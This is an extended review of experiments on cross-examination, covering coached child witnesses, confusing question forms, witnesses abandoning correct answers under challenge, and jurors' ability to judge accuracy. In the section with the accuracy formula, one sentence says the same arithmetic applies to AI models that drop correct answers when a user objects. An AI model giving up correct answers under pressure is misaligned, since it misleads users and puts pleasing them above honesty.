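Few experiments have tested cross-examination on witnesses known to be lying, and most of those used children. Fogliati and Bussey (2015), in *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*, staged an event for 149 children in two age groups, averaging about 6 and nearly 9 years old. They coached some children to report a misdeed they had not witnessed, and others to deny one they had. A third group saw the misdeed and received no coaching. Every child had a direct examination, then either a second direct examination or a cross-examination.

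Most of the coached children lied at first. Cross-examination led more of them to tell the truth than a repeat of the direct examination did, as Wigmore would have predicted. But it also led uncoached children to withdraw true allegations and made the children less accurate about neutral events.

*The Diagnostic Value of Children's Responses to Cross-Examination Questioning* (Zajac, Irvine, Ingram and Jack, 2016) shows why the first result is less encouraging than it sounds. Children aged 6 to 11 played computer games with a parent. Half of the parents coached their child to claim falsely that two activities had taken place. In the other pairs, the activities really happened. The researchers then challenged the 56 children who reported both activities, truly or falsely, in the style of a cross-examiner. The liars became more accurate and the truth-tellers became correspondingly less accurate,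 so a child's response to the challenge did not reveal whether the child had lied.

The likely reason is that these challenges contained no evidence. *The Effects of Cross-Examination on Children's Reports* (Coburn, 2020) sets out the script that many such experiments follow. The interviewer gets the child to confirm the earlier answer, asks several confusing or irrelevant questions, asks whether the child is sure, and then expresses disbelief and suggests another explanation. As in the police-station experiment, the interviewer challenges right and wrong answers in the same way. If four children in ten give way, four in ten liars will end up telling the truth, and four in ten honest children will end up saying something false. Russell also pressed Pigott hard, but he had evidence in the form of a letter that an honest Pigott would not have written.

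Cross-examination does not always bring out the truth from a child who is hiding something. In a 2014 experiment by Fogliati and Bussey that Coburn describes, a visitor teaching children about healthy food ripped a special poster, as if by accident, and hoped aloud that nobody would notice. Cross-examined children were no more likely to report this than children who answered direct questions twice, and the older ones were less likely to. It is not clear why cross-examination led children to abandon coached lies but did not make them more likely to report the ripped poster.

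Milder methods may expose lies just as well. In *The effects of cross-examination on children's reports*, a 2014 doctoral thesis that went online later, Fogliati (2022) tested an alternative form of cross-examination on 157 children aged 8 to 10. The alternative uncovered as many coached lies as the conventional form and did less damage to true reports. In *Lie for Me*, 34 of 54 children falsely accused a performer of breaking a test tube when an interviewer bluntly asked them to. A week later, a new interviewer told them that the first one had made mistakes, and most of them took the accusation back. But those children had told a small lie for a stranger, and a child who lies for a parent in a custody case has much more reason to keep up the lie.

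Saykaly (2015), in *Assessing the Veracity of Children's Reports*, tried to make lies harder to sustain by asking children aged 9 to 12 to recount events in reverse order, without leading questions. About 69% of the children, liars and truth-tellers together, kept to their accounts, and the truth-tellers found it easier. But adults who watched, with no outside facts to compare the reports with, could tell true reports from false ones only 52.3% of the time, compared with 49.4% after direct examination.

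### What the method needs, and why honest mistakes escape it

Pigott was unusually vulnerable to cross-examination because he had told a detailed story and had written letters that a cross-examiner could check it against. Many accusations can't be checked this way. If the only question is what two people did alone in a room, a liar can stay close to the truth about everything that leaves a record and invent only the part that leaves none. Wellman also observed that a perjurer's testimony is seldom false from beginning to end, and that the crucial point may be the only lie in it.

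The records also have to reach the lawyer before the trial. Daniel's lawyer cannot use the car-park receipt if it is in a police file that nobody has handed over. Someone must then read the file, see that the time matters, and check that Ruth's son was not driving. This takes hours, and the fees Griffin describes for court-appointed lawyers cover almost no preparation.

Even a well-prepared lawyer needs the witness to make definite claims. Pigott said "I do not recollect" many times, but only after he had sworn to things that the letter contradicted. If he had claimed a poor memory from the start, Russell would have had no definite claim to disprove. Russell could have argued that such forgetfulness was suspicious, but honest witnesses forget things too.

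The method is much less useful when Ruth is sincere but mistaken. She was at home, looked out of the window and saw a man at the bakery. She will commit herself to all of this, and every record will support her. Her only mistake is about whose face she saw, and no receipt shows that. If Daniel has an alibi, the lawyer can prove it without questioning Ruth. She may still believe that she saw him because, as Epstein argued, such a witness usually does not know what caused her mistake.

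With such a witness, Wellman instead advised the lawyer to be courteous, make it plain that nobody doubts her honesty, and explore how well she could see and how she came to her belief. He expected this to bring out the weak points in her testimony, though he thought it absurd to suppose she would readily admit a mistake. A lawyer who tries to trap her will probably catch her only on some minor detail. If jurors reject her identification of Daniel because of that slip, they will be right only by luck, since the same slip would have counted against her even if she had really seen him.

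## Question forms that confuse witnesses

A witness can remember an event correctly and still answer wrongly because she misunderstood the question. This is a failure of expression, like Ruth's remark that Daniel "was at the window", except that here the lawyer's wording causes it. Patient questions about the lamp and the distance help a jury judge an honest witness only if she understands them.

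### Six common forms

A negative question contains the word "not", as in "Is it not right that the street lamp was out?" A double negative contains two negative words. In a real example from Zajac and colleagues, a lawyer asked a child, "So neither of your brothers weren't there?", which has no clear meaning even in writing.

A tag question is a statement with a short question added to the end. The University of Gloucestershire's *Why directive-leading questions are not useful in court* compares three ways of raising the same subject. "Did anything happen?" suggests no answer. "Did he touch you?" introduces the idea of touching but leaves the answer open. The tag question "He didn't touch you, did he?" presses the witness to say no.

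A multi-part question asks several things but seeks one answer. In an article for the British Academy, the psychologist Mark Kebbell quotes a lawyer who asked a witness whether she had felt upset on arriving at a discotheque. Without waiting for an answer, the lawyer suggested that she had seemed her normal happy self "because nothing had happened". If she said yes, she might mean only that she had looked cheerful, but the jury could think she was withdrawing the whole complaint.

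An embedded clause places one claim inside another, where a witness may accept it without noticing. *Strange language*, a 1988 study of Australian child witnesses by Mark and Roslin Brennan, quotes a lawyer suggesting that a child was "not sure whether you said those things to the Principal which are wrong". Either a yes or a no seems to concede that the things were wrong. Clauses about time are especially hard for young children. Department of Justice Canada's *Language development in children* notes that children start using time words before they understand them correctly, so a child who says "before" may still misunderstand a question that contains it.

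A sudden change of topic can confuse a witness even when each question is easy. The Brennans reprint the testimony of a 13-year-old they call Beverley, who had accused her stepfather of sexual abuse. The stepfather's lawyer was asking whom she had told, but within a few questions he had moved on to whether her stepfather had once saved her life, whether she was epileptic, and whether she and her stepfather supported the same rugby league team. Beverley could answer all of these questions, but she had little chance to work out how the lawyer would use her answers.

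### Two readings of "yes"

Early in the cross-examination, the lawyer suggested to Beverley that she did not like her stepfather. She said no, meaning that she did not like him. Later he asked, "you do not remember if you heard Sonia leave the room do you?", and she said yes. She could have meant either that she did not remember or that she did. The lawyer went on to his next question without finding out which.

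French has a separate word, *si*, for contradicting a negative, but English has only "yes" and "no". English speakers usually make their meaning clear by adding a few words, such as "Yes, I do", but a witness cannot do this when the lawyer insists on one-word answers.

Questions that begin "Is it not right that..." are also confusing, because "yes" literally means that the statement is not right, but in ordinary English it means that the statement is right. At Beverley's hearing, the lawyer followed ordinary usage. When he asked her to confirm some harmless fact and added "is that not right?", she said yes, and he took it as agreement. Researchers who use such questions in experiments have to decide which answer to count as correct, and their choice can affect the results.

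### What children can follow

The Brennans asked 30 children aged 6 to 15, from three schools in New South Wales, to repeat questions aloud. They reasoned that a child who could not repeat a question had not taken it in. Each child heard 20 questions drawn at random from cross-examinations of children, 20 that the Brennans had picked from the same transcripts because they looked hard, five from teachers and five from counsellors. The children kept the sense of nearly all the counsellors' questions, about 80% of the teachers', about 60% of the randomly drawn cross-examination questions and 15% of the hard ones.

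The 60% figure is the better guide to a courtroom, since the Brennans chose the hard questions for their difficulty. But even that figure measures repetition rather than understanding. The 6-year-olds repeated half of the hard questions word for word, while the 11- and 12-year-olds repeated none. The Brennans suspected that the youngest children were echoing sounds without looking for meaning. One child repeated a long question beginning "Would it be incorrect to suggest" almost intact, but changed "incorrect" to "correct". A child who heard it that way would have given the opposite of the intended answer.

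Perry and colleagues (1995) tested understanding more directly. They showed a video to 120 people, 30 each from kindergarten, fourth grade, ninth grade and college. They then asked half their questions in what they called "lawyerese" and half in simple words, keeping both versions the same length so that length could not explain any difference. Lawyerese confused every group, including the college students. The hardest questions had multiple parts that called for incompatible answers.

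The participants were also poor at noticing their own confusion. Zajac and colleagues report that over 90% could tell whether they had understood a simple question, but when they believed they had understood a question in lawyerese, only 54% were right. Children often won't notice that they don't understand a question, so a judge's instruction to speak up when that happens will often fail.

### Adults and confident mistakes

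Adults make similar mistakes. Kebbell and Giles (2000), in *Some experimental influences of lawyers' complicated questions on eyewitness confidence and accuracy*, showed people a video and questioned them a week later, half of them in confusing language and half in plain language. The confusing questions lowered accuracy. Both groups said they were "absolutely sure" equally often. Those answers were almost always right in the plain-language group but much less reliable in the other, so a juror who relied on a witness's certainty would not have noticed the difference.

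In a 2010 experiment by Kebbell and colleagues, participants watched a video of an assault. Some then answered questions such as "Is it true that the woman went into the house?" Others, asked questions such as "Is it not true that the woman did not go into the house?", were 41% less accurate. Henderson and Buries (2014), in *Confusion in the courtroom*, gave 124 teenagers their questions in a written booklet. Negatives, double negatives and difficult syntax or vocabulary still lowered accuracy, even without a lawyer present to intimidate them.

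The evidence on tag questions is mixed. *Rethinking Leading* (2015) describes an experiment by Wheatcroft and Woods (2010), who compared "The young woman who answered the door had long hair, didn't she?" with "Did the young woman who answered the door have long hair?" Adults were significantly less accurate when the question had a tag. Gous and Wheatcroft, in *Directive Leading Questions and Preparation Technique Effects on Witness Accuracy*, also found that tags harmed accuracy most, in a study of 60 mock witnesses. But Kebbell and Giles found that negatives and double negatives reduced correct answers, while leading questions did not. Their experiment and that of Wheatcroft and Woods had only about 10 to 20 people in each condition, so either result could be due to chance.

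### Wade and Spearing's two experiments

Wade and Spearing (2022) compared the forms systematically, with more people. In their first experiment, 181 adults watched a narrated slideshow of a woman stealing from a university department, then answered 20 simple yes-or-no questions about it. Three to five days later, 151 of them answered another 20 questions, four in each of five forms: simple, negative, double negative, leading, and leading with feedback. The leading questions ended in a tag, and half of them suggested the right answer. In the feedback version, anyone who rejected the suggestion was told that most people had agreed with it and had to answer again. The other 30, the control group, answered only simple questions both times.

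Participants did worse on negative and double negative questions than on simple ones. Leading questions made no significant difference, with or without feedback. Without feedback, participants answered 80% of leading questions correctly when the suggestion was true and 73% when it was false, compared with 73% of simple questions.

The response times suggest that the negatives were hard to work out. Participants took an average of 7.6 seconds to answer a simple question, 8.1 for a leading one, 10.2 for a negative and 13.6 for a double negative. They added an optional typed explanation to only 11% of their yes-or-no answers, but those answers were more accurate, especially on negatives and double negatives. Some participants evidently remembered the detail but chose the wrong one of "yes" and "no".

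Other participants may have given a reasonable answer that the researchers marked wrong. If the thief had tried to open blue lockers, Wade and Spearing counted "no" as the correct answer to a question of the form "Is it not right that the lockers were blue?" Most English speakers would say "yes" to mean that the lockers were blue, and a court would understand them that way. Wade and Spearing acknowledge that participants who treated a negative question like a simple one would be marked wrong even if they remembered the event well. Based on a calculation from the study's totals, participants got roughly half of the negative and double negative questions right. Guessing would produce that score, but so would an even split between people who read "not" literally and people who didn't.

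The scoring rule came from earlier research by Kebbell and a colleague, so it may have exaggerated the harm in some older experiments too. The slow responses still show that the wording causes difficulty. If some witnesses read the question one way and some the other, a lawyer who gets a bare "yes" cannot tell what the witness remembers.

Wade and Spearing were surprised that the leading questions did no harm. Since 16 of the 20 questions took an unusual form, they wondered whether people had become suspicious and guessed that any suggestion was probably false. Their second experiment tested this on 352 people by making only four of the 20 later questions unusual. This time the first test used open questions, such as what colour the lockers were, and every leading question suggested a wrong answer. If suspicion had protected people before, they should now have been easier to mislead, but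 they did better on leading questions than on simple ones. Negative questions again lowered accuracy, but the drop for double negatives was no longer significant. Wade and Spearing think the first test may have strengthened people's memories before anyone tried to mislead them.

The second experiment makes leading questions look better than they are. The right answer to them was always "no", so anyone who tended to reject loaded questions would score well without remembering much. The first experiment shows some sign of this tendency. People who had rejected a true suggestion mostly kept rejecting it after hearing that others agreed with it, and only 28% ended up with the right answer. The feedback score in the second experiment also leaves out 66 people who accepted the false suggestion immediately and so never got feedback. Of the 255 who rejected it, 13 accepted it after feedback, giving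 a score of 95%. If the 66 count as errors, the score is 75%.

In the first experiment, the control group's accuracy also fell between the two tests, from 73% to 65%, although it answered only simple questions. The cross-examined group began at 77%, and the published counts of changed answers imply that it also finished at about 65% across all five question forms. Its accuracy therefore fell 12 points, compared with 9 for the controls, so most of the loss might have happened without any confusing questions, and forgetting probably explains part of it.

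On simple questions, the cross-examined group did significantly better than the controls in the second test (73% against 65%). Wade and Spearing suggest that the odd questions made people check their memories more carefully. This is possible, but with only 30 controls, the evidence is limited. The comparison between question forms is more reliable, because the same 151 people answered all five forms.

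Participants in these experiments were not questioned by a lawyer. They answered at their own computers with no time limit and could reread each question. Real witnesses also usually wait months rather than days to testify, so their memories have longer to fade. The results for leading questions are therefore weak evidence of how a nervous witness would respond under pressure. Negatives would probably be more confusing for a witness who hears the question only once.

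### Why lawyers use these forms

Lawyers use confusing question forms partly because they want control, which is also why they prefer leading questions. Kebbell's article describes a study of 16 serious cases, including rapes and robberies, in which 83% of cross-examination questions needed only a yes or no. Such questions stop a witness from adding the kind of explanation that was associated with better answers in Wade and Spearing's experiments.

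Lawyers also confuse witnesses out of habit. Schuman, Bala and Lee (1999) observe in *Developmentally Appropriate Questions for Child Witnesses* that lawyers use double negatives and confusing sentences even with adults, often without realising the effect. Lawyers on the witness's own side do it too. The prosecutor asked Beverley whether the police had "apprehended" her, and when she said "Pardon", he changed the word to "caught".

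Lawyers sometimes confuse witnesses deliberately. Zajac and colleagues found advice in legal textbooks to take one's own witnesses through events in order but to question the other side's witnesses indirectly, so that those witnesses cannot see where the questions are going. Indirect questioning has a legitimate use against a liar, as in Russell's questioning of Pigott. A double negative is much harder to defend on those grounds, because it hides no evidence from a liar and lets him give an ambiguous answer that he can later explain away.

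Transcripts show that these forms are common, at least with children. *The structural linguistic complexity of lawyers' questions and children's responses* (2018) covers 56 Scottish trials and uses eight measures of complexity, such as the number of clauses and false starts. Defence lawyers asked more complex questions than prosecutors, and tag questions were among the most complex. Lawyers did not simplify their questions for younger children. Open invitations to describe what happened were also complex, so a lawyer who gives up leading questions is not necessarily easier to follow. In Australian child sexual abuse trials, the format of lawyers' questions did not improve over about 60 years.

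Practice may have changed since these transcripts were made. Hayden Henderson's *An Evaluation of English Crown Courts with and without Special Measures* describes how, in some English cases, judges and lawyers now hold a hearing before cross-examination to agree how to accommodate a vulnerable witness. Older transcripts may therefore contain more confusing questions than a child in those courts would face today. They are probably a better guide to what an ordinary adult like Ruth can expect, because the hearings are not meant for her.

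## Honest witnesses who change correct answers when challenged

A witness can understand a question, remember the right answer, and still change it because the questioner seems sure she is wrong, so plain wording does not protect her. The best-known evidence comes from the police-station experiment that Zajac and Hayne published in 2003. They and their colleagues later repeated it with older children and with shorter delays. Other researchers have staged different events and had trial lawyers or trainee barristers ask the questions.

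### Eight months after a trip to the police station

In Zajac and Hayne's study, 5- and 6-year-olds toured police cells, looked at police cars, gave a fingerprint and posed for mug shots. According to Coburn, two weeks after the visit and again at four weeks, an interviewer falsely told half of the children that they had tried on handcuffs and that a woman had come in to report her son's bicycle stolen. The other half, the control group, heard nothing false.

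Six weeks after the visit, each child told an interviewer everything they could remember, then answered four yes-or-no questions, two about real events (the photograph and the police car) and two about the invented ones. A video of this interview served as the direct examination. Eight months later, the children watched their videos, and a new interviewer tried to talk them out of all four answers.

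The interviewer followed the usual script of confirmation, confusing questions and disbelief, asking up to ten questions about each answer. In the ninth, the interviewer gave a reason for the disbelief, such as "I think someone just told you to say that". If the child still didn't change the answer, the interviewer asked, "But that might be the case, don't you think?" The interviewer stayed pleasant throughout.

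Under this treatment, 85% of the children changed at least one answer, and a third changed all four. They were as likely to abandon a correct answer as a wrong one. Their final accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from 50%, even among children who had started with four correct answers. The misled children had errors to correct, but the challenge did not help them, and they changed no more answers than the control children.

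Guessing would also produce a score of 50%, but the children may not have been guessing. The interviewer always pushed the child to abandon the first answer, so a child with a perfect memory who gave way on two questions out of four would also score 50%. The tenth question was also easy to agree to, since a careful adult might agree that almost anything "might be the case". Some children who gave way only at that point may have been conceding a possibility without retracting their answer. A trial lawyer could still use that concession effectively in a closing speech.

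### Older children and less confident ones

In *The negative effect of cross‐examination style questioning on children's accuracy*, Zajac and Hayne (2006) repeated the experiment with 9- and 10-year-olds. These children resisted the questioning better, but 70% still changed at least one answer, and as a group they abandoned 43% of their correct answers.

The older children, unlike the younger ones, were more likely to change a wrong answer than a correct one, as a defender of cross-examination would hope, but their overall accuracy still fell. According to Coburn's account of the results, the drop occurred among the children whom nobody had misled. The misled children finished about as accurate as they began. Children who start out mostly right have many correct answers to lose and few errors to fix, so a challenge can lower their accuracy even if it is more likely to change a wrong answer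 than a correct one.

Children of the same age also differ in how much cross-examination affects them. When Zajac, Jury and O'Neill (2009) cross-examined 5- and 6-year-olds, almost all became less accurate, but the worst affected were those whose teachers rated them low in self-esteem, self-confidence and assertiveness. They point out that abused children tend to score low on the same measures, so the children who most need courts to believe them may be the easiest to persuade to change a true account. Intelligence and language ability, within the normal range, made little difference.

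### Separating the challenge from repetition and delay

Witnesses can change their answers when a question is simply repeated, without any challenge. In *The effect of question repetition within interviews on young children's eyewitness recall*, 136 children aged 5, 7 and 9 watched a 15-minute presentation and answered 20 questions about it a week later. The interviewer asked each question three times in the same session. The children kept the same answer to only three-quarters of the questions, though they changed their answers most on the unanswerable ones. A count of changed answers therefore can't show the effect of a challenge without a comparison group that is asked again but not challenged.

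In O'Neill and Zajac's 2012 experiment, accuracy fell even among children who just heard the original questions again, but it fell several times more among those who were cross-examined. Fogliati and Bussey (2014), in *The effects of cross-examination on children's reports of neutral and transgressive events*, found an even clearer difference among 120 children aged about 6 and 8. Children who had two direct examinations were equally accurate in both, but those whose second interview was a cross-examination became less accurate about neutral events, even though it immediately followed the first.

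Forgetting does not explain the harm either. Righarts and colleagues (2015), whose study Coburn summarises, took another group of 5- and 6-year-olds to the police station and interviewed them within days. They cross-examined some of the children one to three days after that and the rest eight months later. In all, 78% changed at least one answer, and the delay made no difference. O'Neill and Zajac did find that a six-month wait was worse than a one-week wait for their younger children, so courts still have reason to hold trials sooner, though this would not solve the problem.

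Most of these interviewers followed a fixed script. In *Cross-examination: The Testimony of Children With and Without Intellectual Disabilities* (Bettenay, Ridley and colleagues, 2014), nine trainee barristers also worked from set questions but tailored them to what each child had said. The 90 witnesses, aged 4 to 11, had watched a magic show ten months earlier. Each child faced 12 challenges of up to four steps, and the barrister ended each one as soon as the child gave way. Only two children held out on all 12, and on average the children gave way on at least half. Children with intellectual disabilities did not reliably do worse than the others. The researchers counted "They might be" as giving way, and they did not measure accuracy. Their result is good evidence that children yield easily to a trained questioner, but it does not show how much less accurate their testimony becomes.

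Much of this research comes from one group. Department of Justice Canada's *VII Children’s in-court evidence* states that children are much less accurate in cross-examination than in direct examination, citing six studies published between 2003 and 2014. Zajac is an author of all six. Fogliati and Bussey reached the same finding independently in Australia, as did Coburn in Canada with 222 children. Because the review cites other work as recent as 2025, the age of the six studies suggests that researchers have done little new work on the basic experiment in the past few years.

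Children also change their answers when challenged in real courtrooms. In transcripts of 21 cross-examinations containing nearly 3,000 questions, about three-quarters of the children changed part of their testimony, and some withdrew their allegations altogether. A leading question or an attack on the child's credibility came just before 95% of the changes, but this is partly to be expected because most questions in cross-examination are leading. Zajac and Cannan (2009) found very similar results in a second set of transcripts.

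### Adults under challenge

Valentine and Maras (2011), in *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, showed 22 students a video of a staged theft. Some watched alone. Others watched in pairs and then discussed it, without knowing that each partner had seen a slightly different version. The discussion made their recall less accurate. About four weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined all the students using ordinary courtroom techniques. The barrister knew of four points on which a change of testimony would help an imaginary client.

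Of the 22 students, 16 (73%) changed their answer on at least one of the four points. Three changed three answers and nobody changed all four. Accuracy fell by 26%, and the students changed both correct and incorrect answers. Those who had not discussed the video with a partner were more accurate at first, but by the end they were no more accurate than those who had. The study was too small to rule out a modest remaining difference between the groups. Because the barrister cross-examined everyone, some of the fall in accuracy may also be due to ordinary forgetting over the four weeks.

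Jack and Zajac (2014), in *The effect of age and reminders on witnesses' responses to cross-examination-style questioning*, controlled for forgetting by comparing each witness's responses with and without a challenge. They showed a film of a non-violent crime to 128 people in three age groups (9 to 11, 14 to 16, and 25 to 60) and asked eight yes-or-no questions about it 45 minutes later. After eight months, an interviewer challenged each person on four of the answers and repeated the other four questions without a challenge. A typical challenge was that "most people who saw that clip" had said the opposite. People of all ages changed more answers when challenged than when they just heard the question again. The harm to accuracy shrank with age, and Jack and Zajac express concern about children and adolescents, not adults.

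The adults in Wade and Spearing's online experiments rarely gave in when they read that most people disagreed with them, but their memories were only a few days old and they faced no interviewer. An adult's resistance probably depends a good deal on how fresh the memory is and who asks the questions.

Adults also changed their answers about a more upsetting event. In *Trauma memories on trial* (2017), participants watched a film of a graphic car accident and then answered questions about it, some of which were misleading. Two days later a second interviewer cross-examined them. Participants were willing to change their answers whether or not the first interview had distorted their memories. If cross-examination corrected distorted memories, only the participants who had been misled should have changed their answers.

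### Compliance or altered memory

A witness who changes a correct answer may still privately believe the original, which psychologists call compliance, or the questioning may have altered her memory so that she now believes the new answer. For example, Ruth might see a burglar wearing a cap but later say he was bareheaded. If she said so just to end an argument, further questioning can still elicit the correct answer, but it cannot if she now remembers him bareheaded.

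Righarts and colleagues tested this by asking their four original questions again a week after the cross-examination. A new interviewer, who had gone with the children to the police station but had not questioned them before, told them that she knew what had really happened and asked them just to tell the truth. Most of the changed answers reverted, and accuracy returned to its original level. Evidently the children had still remembered the visit when they denied parts of it. If they were only going along with the interviewer who cross-examined them, they probably believed their corrections of earlier errors no more than their retractions of correct answers, and some of those errors presumably came back too.

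Recovery is less likely in a courtroom. The prosecutor usually re-examines the witness immediately, in the same intimidating room. The prosecutor also did not see the event and normally may not ask leading questions. A child may also find it harder to change her answer back in front of the lawyer who has just told her she is wrong.

Coburn thinks children comply because they assume that adults know more than children and mean what they say. A child may not realise that a lawyer can suggest an explanation without believing it. Police interviewers often try to counter these assumptions by telling children that the interviewer was not there, that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer, and that they should correct any mistakes. Cross-examiners do not give these instructions.

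Jack and Zajac's experiment also seems to support compliance as the explanation. Half of their witnesses listened to a recording of their first interview before the second one. The recording made them less likely to change their answers when a question was repeated, but not when the interviewer challenged them, which suggests that forgetting was not the cause. Coburn notices a weakness in this argument. Every challenge began by restating the witness's earlier answer, so even witnesses who had not heard the recording were reminded of what they had said.

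A weak memory of the event still makes it easier for a witness to give way. Bettenay and colleagues mixed 11 plain questions about the magic show in with their challenges, and the children who answered these poorly gave way more often and sooner. Once the researchers took this into account, age no longer predicted who would hold out. This is compatible with Zajac and colleagues' report that general memory ability hardly matters, since a child with an average memory may remember one magic show very well. A lawyer's confidence probably has more influence on a child who is already unsure.

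Some of the damage can also last. In Coburn's own experiment, children saw either one magic show or five similar ones. They then had a direct examination, either a cross-examination or a second direct examination, and a re-examination that encouraged them to answer as they remembered the show. By a strict measure, re-examination restored accuracy for details that normally varied from show to show. It did not fully restore accuracy for a one-off surprise. By a broader measure, children who had seen one show recovered but those who had seen five did not. This is worrying because at least half of abused children have suffered repeated abuse, and most courts expect them to describe a particular occasion.

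In *Lie for Me*, about a third of the children who had falsely accused the performer at an interviewer's request repeated the accusation a week later, and five children claimed to have seen the breakage. They may have come to believe the accusation, or they may have been keeping their story consistent.

Some evidence suggests lasting change in adults as well. Segovia (2014), in *The Legal System and Memory for Analogue Traumatic Experiences*, cross-examined adults about an upsetting film and then gave them a recognition test. They misremembered clips that had come up in the cross-examination more often than clips that had not. This experiment so closely resembles the one in *Trauma memories on trial* that the two may not be independent evidence. On balance, compliance explains most of the changed answers from young children who experienced something once and remember it well. It explains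 less when witnesses have weak memories or must keep many similar events apart.

### When a challenge does more good than harm

Some studies have found that a challenge can correct false reports. Crossman, Segovia and Miller repeatedly asked children aged 3 to 5 suggestive questions about a harmless event, until some formed false beliefs about it. Three months later, experienced trial lawyers conducted unscripted examinations and cross-examinations of 12 of these children. According to Zajac and colleagues, many of the children with false beliefs became accurate under cross-examination. The overall gains were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 12 children. Fogliati and Bussey likewise found in 2015 that cross-examination undid coached lies, but it also damaged true reports.

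These results are less contradictory than they appear, because the witnesses started from different places. Suppose that a share *a* of a witness's answers is correct to begin with. A challenge flips a share *c* of the correct answers to wrong ones and a share *w* of the wrong answers to correct ones. Then:

accuracy afterwards = *a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)*w*

The first term counts the correct answers that survive, and the second counts the errors that the challenge puts right. Accuracy rises only if the corrected errors outnumber the spoiled answers, which means that (1 − *a*)*w* must be greater than *ac*. Rearranging gives the condition

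*w*/*c* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

If a witness is right nine times out of ten, wrong answers must be more than nine times as likely to flip as correct ones for a challenge to improve her accuracy. If she is right half the time, wrong answers need only be slightly more likely to flip. Gains and losses cancel out at a starting accuracy of *w*/(*c* + *w*), where *c* and *w* are the chances that a correct answer and a wrong answer will flip. A challenge helps witnesses who start below that accuracy and harms those who start above it. The same arithmetic applies to anything that answers questions, including AI models that drop correct answers when a user objects.

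The 5- and 6-year-olds in the original police-station experiment were about as likely to change a correct answer as to correct a wrong one. Challenging such children improves their accuracy only if they are wrong more often than right. The 9- and 10-year-olds changed 43% of their correct answers. At that rate, a challenge would lower the accuracy of any group that started above 70%, even if it corrected every error.

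Challenging a witness's answers can lower overall accuracy even when it corrects a larger share of wrong answers than it spoils of correct ones, as Righarts and colleagues' figures show. Coburn reports that 51% of changes went towards accuracy and 35% went away from it. Since these figures do not add up to 100%, they make more sense as the shares of wrong and correct answers that changed. On that reading, a challenge lowers overall accuracy if more than about 59% of the answers were correct at first. The children in the study had made few errors before they were challenged, and only five of them (7%) became more accurate.

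Wade and Spearing's first experiment gives all three numbers for adults. Before the cross-examination, 76.7% of answers were correct. Participants then changed 31.9% of their correct answers and 53.1% of their wrong ones, so the formula gives

0.767 × 0.681 + 0.233 × 0.531 = 0.522 + 0.124 = 0.646

or about 65%. Out of every 1,000 answers, participants spoiled about 245 correct ones and put right about 124 wrong ones. Their wrong answers were about 1.7 times as likely to change as their correct ones, but at their starting accuracy the ratio would have had to be about 3.3. These rates would have improved the accuracy only of people who started below about 62%.

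Cross-examination did not cause all of that 12-point fall, since the control group fell by 9 points without it. Someone who guessed "yes" to a question on Monday may well guess "no" on Thursday. Guessing again changes answers in both directions without changing average accuracy much, while forgetting lowers the average. To isolate the effect of a challenge, researchers need *c* and *w* for a comparison group too.

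The two rates also depend on how the lawyer questions the witness. If the lawyer only expresses disbelief, witnesses, particularly young children, tend to change correct and wrong answers alike. Evidence such as the car-park receipt can lead them to change wrong answers but keep correct ones. Anything that makes honest witnesses steadier, as practice sessions are meant to do, lowers *c*, but it may also lower *w* if it makes mistaken witnesses more stubborn.

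In the experiments, interviewers usually challenged every answer on their list, whereas a trial lawyer chooses which answers to challenge. If the lawyer challenges only the answers that other evidence contradicts, far fewer of them will be correct to begin with, and the questioning is much more likely to make the testimony more accurate. But Daniel's lawyer will challenge Ruth's identification even if it is the most accurate part of her testimony, because it could convict him.

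## Whether cross-examination helps jurors tell accurate witnesses from inaccurate ones

To test whether cross-examination helps jurors tell accurate witnesses from inaccurate ones, researchers show mock jurors both kinds of witness and count how often the jurors believe each. Cross-examination may help jurors even when it makes a witness less accurate, as it did when Turtle and Wells showed mock jurors the children who had seen a filmed abduction.

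### Measuring discrimination

Suppose that jurors watch 100 accurate witnesses and 100 mistaken ones, with these results:

| | Accurate witnesses | Mistaken witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Jurors believe them | 84 (hits) | 50 (false alarms) |
| Jurors do not believe them | 16 (misses) | 50 (correct rejections) |

Psychologists often summarise such a table with a measure called d-prime, written d′. It assumes that some witnesses make a stronger impression than others, and that jurors believe anyone whose impression passes a certain threshold. The impressions that accurate witnesses make follow one bell curve, and those that mistaken witnesses make follow another. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′:

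d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so *z*(0.50) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. For the table above, d′ is 1 − 0 = 1. Jurors with a d′ of 1 who had to choose between an accurate witness and a mistaken one would choose correctly about 76% of the time. With a d′ of 0 they would choose correctly half the time, and with a negative d′ they would trust mistaken witnesses more than accurate ones.

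Now suppose a fierce cross-examination makes jurors warier of every witness, so they believe only 50 of the accurate witnesses and 16 of the mistaken ones. Then d′ is 0 − (−1), which is still 1. The jurors still make 66 errors, but 50 of them now come from rejecting accurate witnesses rather than from believing mistaken ones. A criminal court might welcome that change, because it protects innocent defendants. But a judge could achieve the same thing by telling jurors to be more cautious. If cross-examination helps jurors tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones, it should raise d′.

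### Staged thefts

Wells, Lindsay and Ferguson (1979) staged the theft of a calculator in front of 127 people, one at a time, and asked them to pick the thief from six photographs. They then cross-examined 24 witnesses who had chosen correctly and 18 who had chosen an innocent person. Half the witnesses faced leading questions and half faced open ones (Cutler and Penrod, 1995, *Mistaken identification*). A group of 201 students acted as jurors and decided whether the identifications were correct.

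Across all 42 witnesses, the jurors' d′ was 0.02, so they could not tell who was right. But their judgments varied with the style of questioning. After open questions, they believed 76% of the accurate witnesses and 86% of the mistaken ones, a d′ of −0.39. After leading questions, they believed 84% of the accurate witnesses and 73% of the mistaken ones, a d′ of 0.35. The improvement for both groups is encouraging for cross-examiners, but it was small. If half of all witnesses were right, a witness whom jurors believed after leading questions would be right only about 54% of the time.

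Unlike the open version, the leading version also tried to bring out contradictions and occasionally asserted something false, according to *Does Cross-Examination Help Jurors Detect Deception?* (Greathouse, 2009). For example, the examiner might suggest that the thief had worn a jacket when she had not. A witness with a clear memory could reject that immediately, so these questions may have tested memory in a way that jurors could see. The experiment cannot show which feature of the leading version helped. Each style of questioning was also tested with only about 12 accurate and 9 mistaken witnesses, so a few unusually convincing people could account for much of the difference in results.

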